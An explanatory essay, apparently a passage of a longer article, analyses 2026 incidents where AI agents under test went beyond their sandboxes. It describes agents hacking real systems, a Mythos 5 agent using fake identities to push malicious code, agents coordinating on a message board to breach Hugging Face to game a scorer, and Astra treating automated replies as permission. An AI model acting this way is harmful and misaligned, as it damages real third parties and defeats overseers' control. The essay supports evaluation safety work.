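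Mohammadi and colleagues tested Atomix with compensation, retries and duplicate detection on simulated customer-service tasks where 30% of tool calls failed. It finished 17 of 30 tasks without leaving stray effects, while most alternatives finished zero to two. But a simpler method that replays from checkpoints finished 16, so this test doesn't show that Atomix's extra mechanisms make it better at recovering from faults. Its advantage is that it holds back irreversible actions.

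### Bold on a copy, careful on the live system

An agent can take more risk at some steps than at others. Suppose it has to change a live database. It can look for an ambitious redesign, which is worth 10 but works in only one attempt out of ten, or make a modest repair, which is worth 6 and always works. It can then apply the change quickly, with a 2% chance of a lasting loss of 100, or carefully, with extra checks that reduce the value by 1.

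| Design | Applying the change | Value if the agent tests on a copy first | Value if every attempt is on the live database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious | Quick | 8 | −10 |
| Ambitious | Careful | 9 | 0 |
| Modest | Quick | 4 | 4 |
| Modest | Careful | 5 | 5 |

With a copy of the database, the agent can discard nine failed designs without affecting the live one, which it has to touch only once. The best policy is to be bold about the design and careful about applying it. This policy gets 9, while an agent that was bold throughout would get 8 and one that was cautious throughout would get 5. Without a copy, the ambitious design takes ten live attempts on average, so the agent should be cautious about both the design and applying it.

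*Speculative Macro Commit for Faster Tool-Using Agents* (Liu, Kundu and Beerel, 2026) describes a way to save time by trying steps in an isolated copy of the environment. While a large model decides on its next step, a smaller, faster model guesses several steps ahead and tries them in the copy. If the large model's choice matches the first guess, the system keeps the remaining guessed steps and their results. On a set of simulated telecom support tasks, this took 18.6% less time than working step by step, with the same overall accuracy. A wrong first guess wastes only computing time, so the small model can guess often. But the large model doesn't choose the later steps, so the method is a poor fit for steps that nobody can undo.

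An agent can safely take risks on a copy only if it cannot reach the live system from there. PocketOS's agent was working in a staging environment, where mistakes should have done little harm, but the token it found also worked on the production database. Railway already offered tokens limited to a single project or environment. Abdelwahab admits that Railway's website did not make clear which kind to choose, and that the easiest option gave more access than the work required.

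## Test runs of 2026 whose effects outlived the reset

Testing an AI agent is like playing from a saved game. Evaluators run the same task many times on temporary machines, score each run and wipe the machines, so a failed run seems to waste only computing time. In 2026, several organizations discovered that some of their test runs had reached real systems, and wiping the temporary machines did not undo the effects on those systems.

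The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models for dangerous abilities, found such a case in July. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its researchers ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, in which agents had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. The researchers had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous activity. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

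Ten of the 122 runs (8.2%) included an unsanctioned action. If every run independently had that chance, 50 runs would have a 98.6% chance of including at least one such action. But the rate differed widely between models.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | Chance of at least one in 50 independent runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | over 99.99% |
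| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 77% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | unknown |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 98.6% |

The 44 clean runs are weak evidence that the other five models are safe. If the true rate of runs with an unsanctioned action were 6.6%, all 44 runs would still be clean 5% of the time, and another 50 runs would include at least one unsanctioned action 97% of the time.

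In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. AISI stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour of the first alert, but the agents' accounts and messages remained on GitHub. AISI needed GitHub's help to remove what the agents had left there and to notify the people they had contacted.

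AISI found no real-world harm from the 19 actions. If they were independent and each had a 15% chance of causing harm, there would still be about a 5% chance that none did. But most came from one agent's sustained effort, so the lack of harm is weaker evidence than it would be if all 19 were independent.

### When one run affects the next

The runs weren't fully independent either. One agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub, and later agents found and used them. Some of the ten runs might have stayed within bounds if an earlier run had left nothing behind. The 8.2% therefore combines the chance that an agent goes out of bounds by itself with the chance that it follows another.

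In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the breach for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems and of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

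The 700 attackers were at most a few percent of all the agents OpenAI launched, but 58% of those that used the board. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part. None of these figures measures how likely an isolated agent would be to attack.

The formula for the chance that something happens at least once in n tries, 1 − (1 − p)^n, assumes the tries are independent. The table shows what can happen when they aren't, for 1,000 agents that each have a 0.1% chance of attacking.

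| How the agents are connected | Chance of any attack | Average number of attackers | Average number if there is an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| They are independent | 63% | 1 | 1.6 |
| A shared fault makes all of them attack or none | 0.1% | 1 | 1,000 |
| Each may start an attack independently, and 58% of the others then join | 63% | about 370 | about 580 |

In the second row, dependence makes an attack much less likely but far larger. In the third, it multiplies the damage without changing the chance of an attack. The Hugging Face attack looks more like the third row, but the agents could also do things together that none could have done alone. That would raise the chance of an attack too. A developer who measured p on isolated agents and put it into the formula would miss both effects.

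Dependence also makes 1,200 agents a smaller sample than they seem. If any two agents' decisions have a correlation of r, n agents give about as much information about the average rate as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent agents. With a correlation of only 0.1, 1,200 agents give about as much information as ten independent ones.

### Taking risks for the group

The agents on the message board could divide up the roles, which runs that cannot communicate are unable to do. Wijk and colleagues describe agents that looked for others with little budget left for their own tasks and persuaded them to try risky experiments. Such an experiment would probably ruin the agent's own run, but an agent with little budget left had less to lose, and hundreds of others could use the result.

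The board also weakened the reset. Resetting an agent's machine returned the agent's memory to an earlier state but left its messages on the board, much as some agents keep notes after a rewind.

The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could get it to accept work that should have failed. By 13 July, they had not found a general way to do this. They believed the scorer would check how they had reached their answers, but Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had not implemented that check. The breach therefore brought the agents little benefit by their own standards, but its effects on Hugging Face remained.

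### Six runs out of 141,006

After OpenAI disclosed the breach, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. It published the results on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In six of the runs, Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations.

Six of the 141,006 runs had effects that outlived the reset, or about one in 23,500. At this rate, 50 independent runs would have a 0.2% chance of including at least one such case, while 141,006 runs would have a 99.8% chance. Four of the six were runs of the same scenario and affected the same organization. If those four count as a single event, the expected number of events in 141,006 runs falls from six to three, and the chance of at least one falls to 95%.

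Anthropic's rate is far below AISI's 8.2%, but the two are hard to compare because AISI repeated one hard challenge with internet access deliberately on, while Anthropic's total covers many kinds of test. Both sets of models ran without the safeguards used in public releases.

The number of runs is also a poor measure of the damage. The four runs that affected one organization extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that was publicly available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model took the company's credentials and used them to reach more of its systems. Removing the package stopped further downloads but could not undo what had happened on those 15 systems.

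The earliest incidents dated from April, and the two organizations that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed anything. A developer that looks only at scores can mistake such a run for an ordinary one and see no harm to weigh against its result.

A later assessment by Anthropic counts four incidents. A wider search, in which Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts flagged by an initial scan, found no others of similar or worse severity. Incidents have also involved other developers' models. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes OpenAI models that broke into a real website during an outside company's tests.

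### Does believing in the reset make an agent bolder?

An agent that thinks it is in a simulation has a reason to be bold, because it expects the evaluators to discard everything it does. The bold act has a 50% chance of winning 10, and the riskiest act has a 2% chance of winning 20. Each has an expected lasting harm of 0.5 per try. If the agent repeats an act until its first win and thinks the harm is real with probability r, it values the bold act at 10 − r and the riskiest act at 20 − 25r. The riskiest act therefore looks better whenever r is below about 42%. If the harm turns out to be real, that act is worth −5 on average.

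Some of the Anthropic cases fit this explanation. In its tests, the models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access. An internal research model stopped its attack when it concluded that its target was real. Mythos 5 considered whether it was on the real internet but persuaded itself that it wasn't. Claude Opus 4.7, however, recognized in all four of its runs that the system was real and continued anyway. Anthropic warns that these incidents are not a controlled comparison of the models.

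AISI later tested the explanation more directly by revisiting its own July incident. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* describes how researchers gave Mythos 5 a summary of its actions so far and let it continue. When they edited the summary to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, the attack rate did not fall. Mythos 5 often acknowledged that an attack would be harmful and attacked anyway, or wrongly concluded that the target was simulated. So a false belief that the target is simulated may sometimes be an excuse for a bold act rather than the reason for it.

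Anthropic also replayed the incident from one point in the transcript. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models. The 83% applies only after the steps that led to that point, so it doesn't conflict with Mythos 5 taking any unsanctioned action in 9 of 43 runs. The high rate suggests that the original attack was not a rare accident of sampling.

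### Simulated and live tests

In September, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra entirely in simulation, again with its classifiers off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that 29.2% of Astra's runs ended in a completed supply-chain attack. For GPT-5.6 Sol the share was 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never completed one. Such an attack plants malicious code in software that others rely on. The attacks were outside the scope of the test, but the developers Astra deceived were simulated, so AISI could discard every effect.

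If each run has a 29.2% chance of a completed attack, ten independent runs have a 97% chance of including at least one. At 6.3% per run, the chance is 48%. The per-run rates count only completed attacks, so they can't be compared directly with July's 8.2%, which counts runs with any unsanctioned action, including failed attempts.

Simulation lets evaluators measure a dangerous tendency without causing the harm. To be 95% confident that a model goes out of bounds in less than 1% of runs, they need about 300 runs without a single case. If the true rate were 8.2%, 300 runs on the live internet would include about 25 with unsanctioned actions against real targets. Evaluators could stop a live test at the first such action, but only if someone noticed it in time.

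A model may behave differently if it notices that its surroundings are simulated, which AISI considers the main limitation of the Astra test. It might attack more freely because it thinks nobody can get hurt, or less freely because it suspects that someone is watching. AISI thinks Astra might attempt the same behavior outside a simulation.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgment. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking permission before an irreversible action protects people only if whoever answers has considered the request.

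AISI now requires a justification for giving agents internet access. It kept internet access off in a test, reported in December, in which agents attacked a simulated company network. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The researchers had asked for these attacks, so the results measure ability rather than a tendency to go out of bounds. A setup error gave both models more access to the simulated network than intended, which made the results harder to interpret but affected no real company.

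### Did free resets in training make the models bolder?

Reinforcement learning may have encouraged risky attempts. It rewards the score of an attempt, and developers often reset the environment before the next one, so damage that does not lower the score has no effect on what the model learns. Training then treats the lasting harm c in the formula G − c/p as zero, which favors the riskiest acts most.

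CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI traced the behavior behind the Hugging Face breach to its research environment, where it appeared more than two months before the breach. Wijk and colleagues also cite OpenAI's statement that agents had used unsanctioned message boards in training since May. This timing does not show what caused the behavior, and Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how it arose in training.

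Another explanation is that some tasks were impossible or seemed impossible to the agents. Many of the OpenAI agents that began looking for ways to cheat had tasks that nobody could solve as intended, and some of AISI's agents wrongly believed the same about theirs. If the cautious act is worth 0 instead of 6, the bold act is better even without reloads. This cannot be the whole explanation, because some of AISI's agents went out of bounds even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

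None of these investigations is known to have measured whether training with free resets made the models take more risks. A direct test would train two copies of a model identically, except that lasting side effects would lower only one copy's score, and then compare the copies in simulation. If the penalty halved a 29.2% rate of unsanctioned attacks, about 120 runs of each copy would be enough to detect the difference four times out of five. If it halved an 8.2% rate, the test would need about 530 runs of each. Doing that second comparison on the live internet instead would involve about 65 runs with unsanctioned actions.
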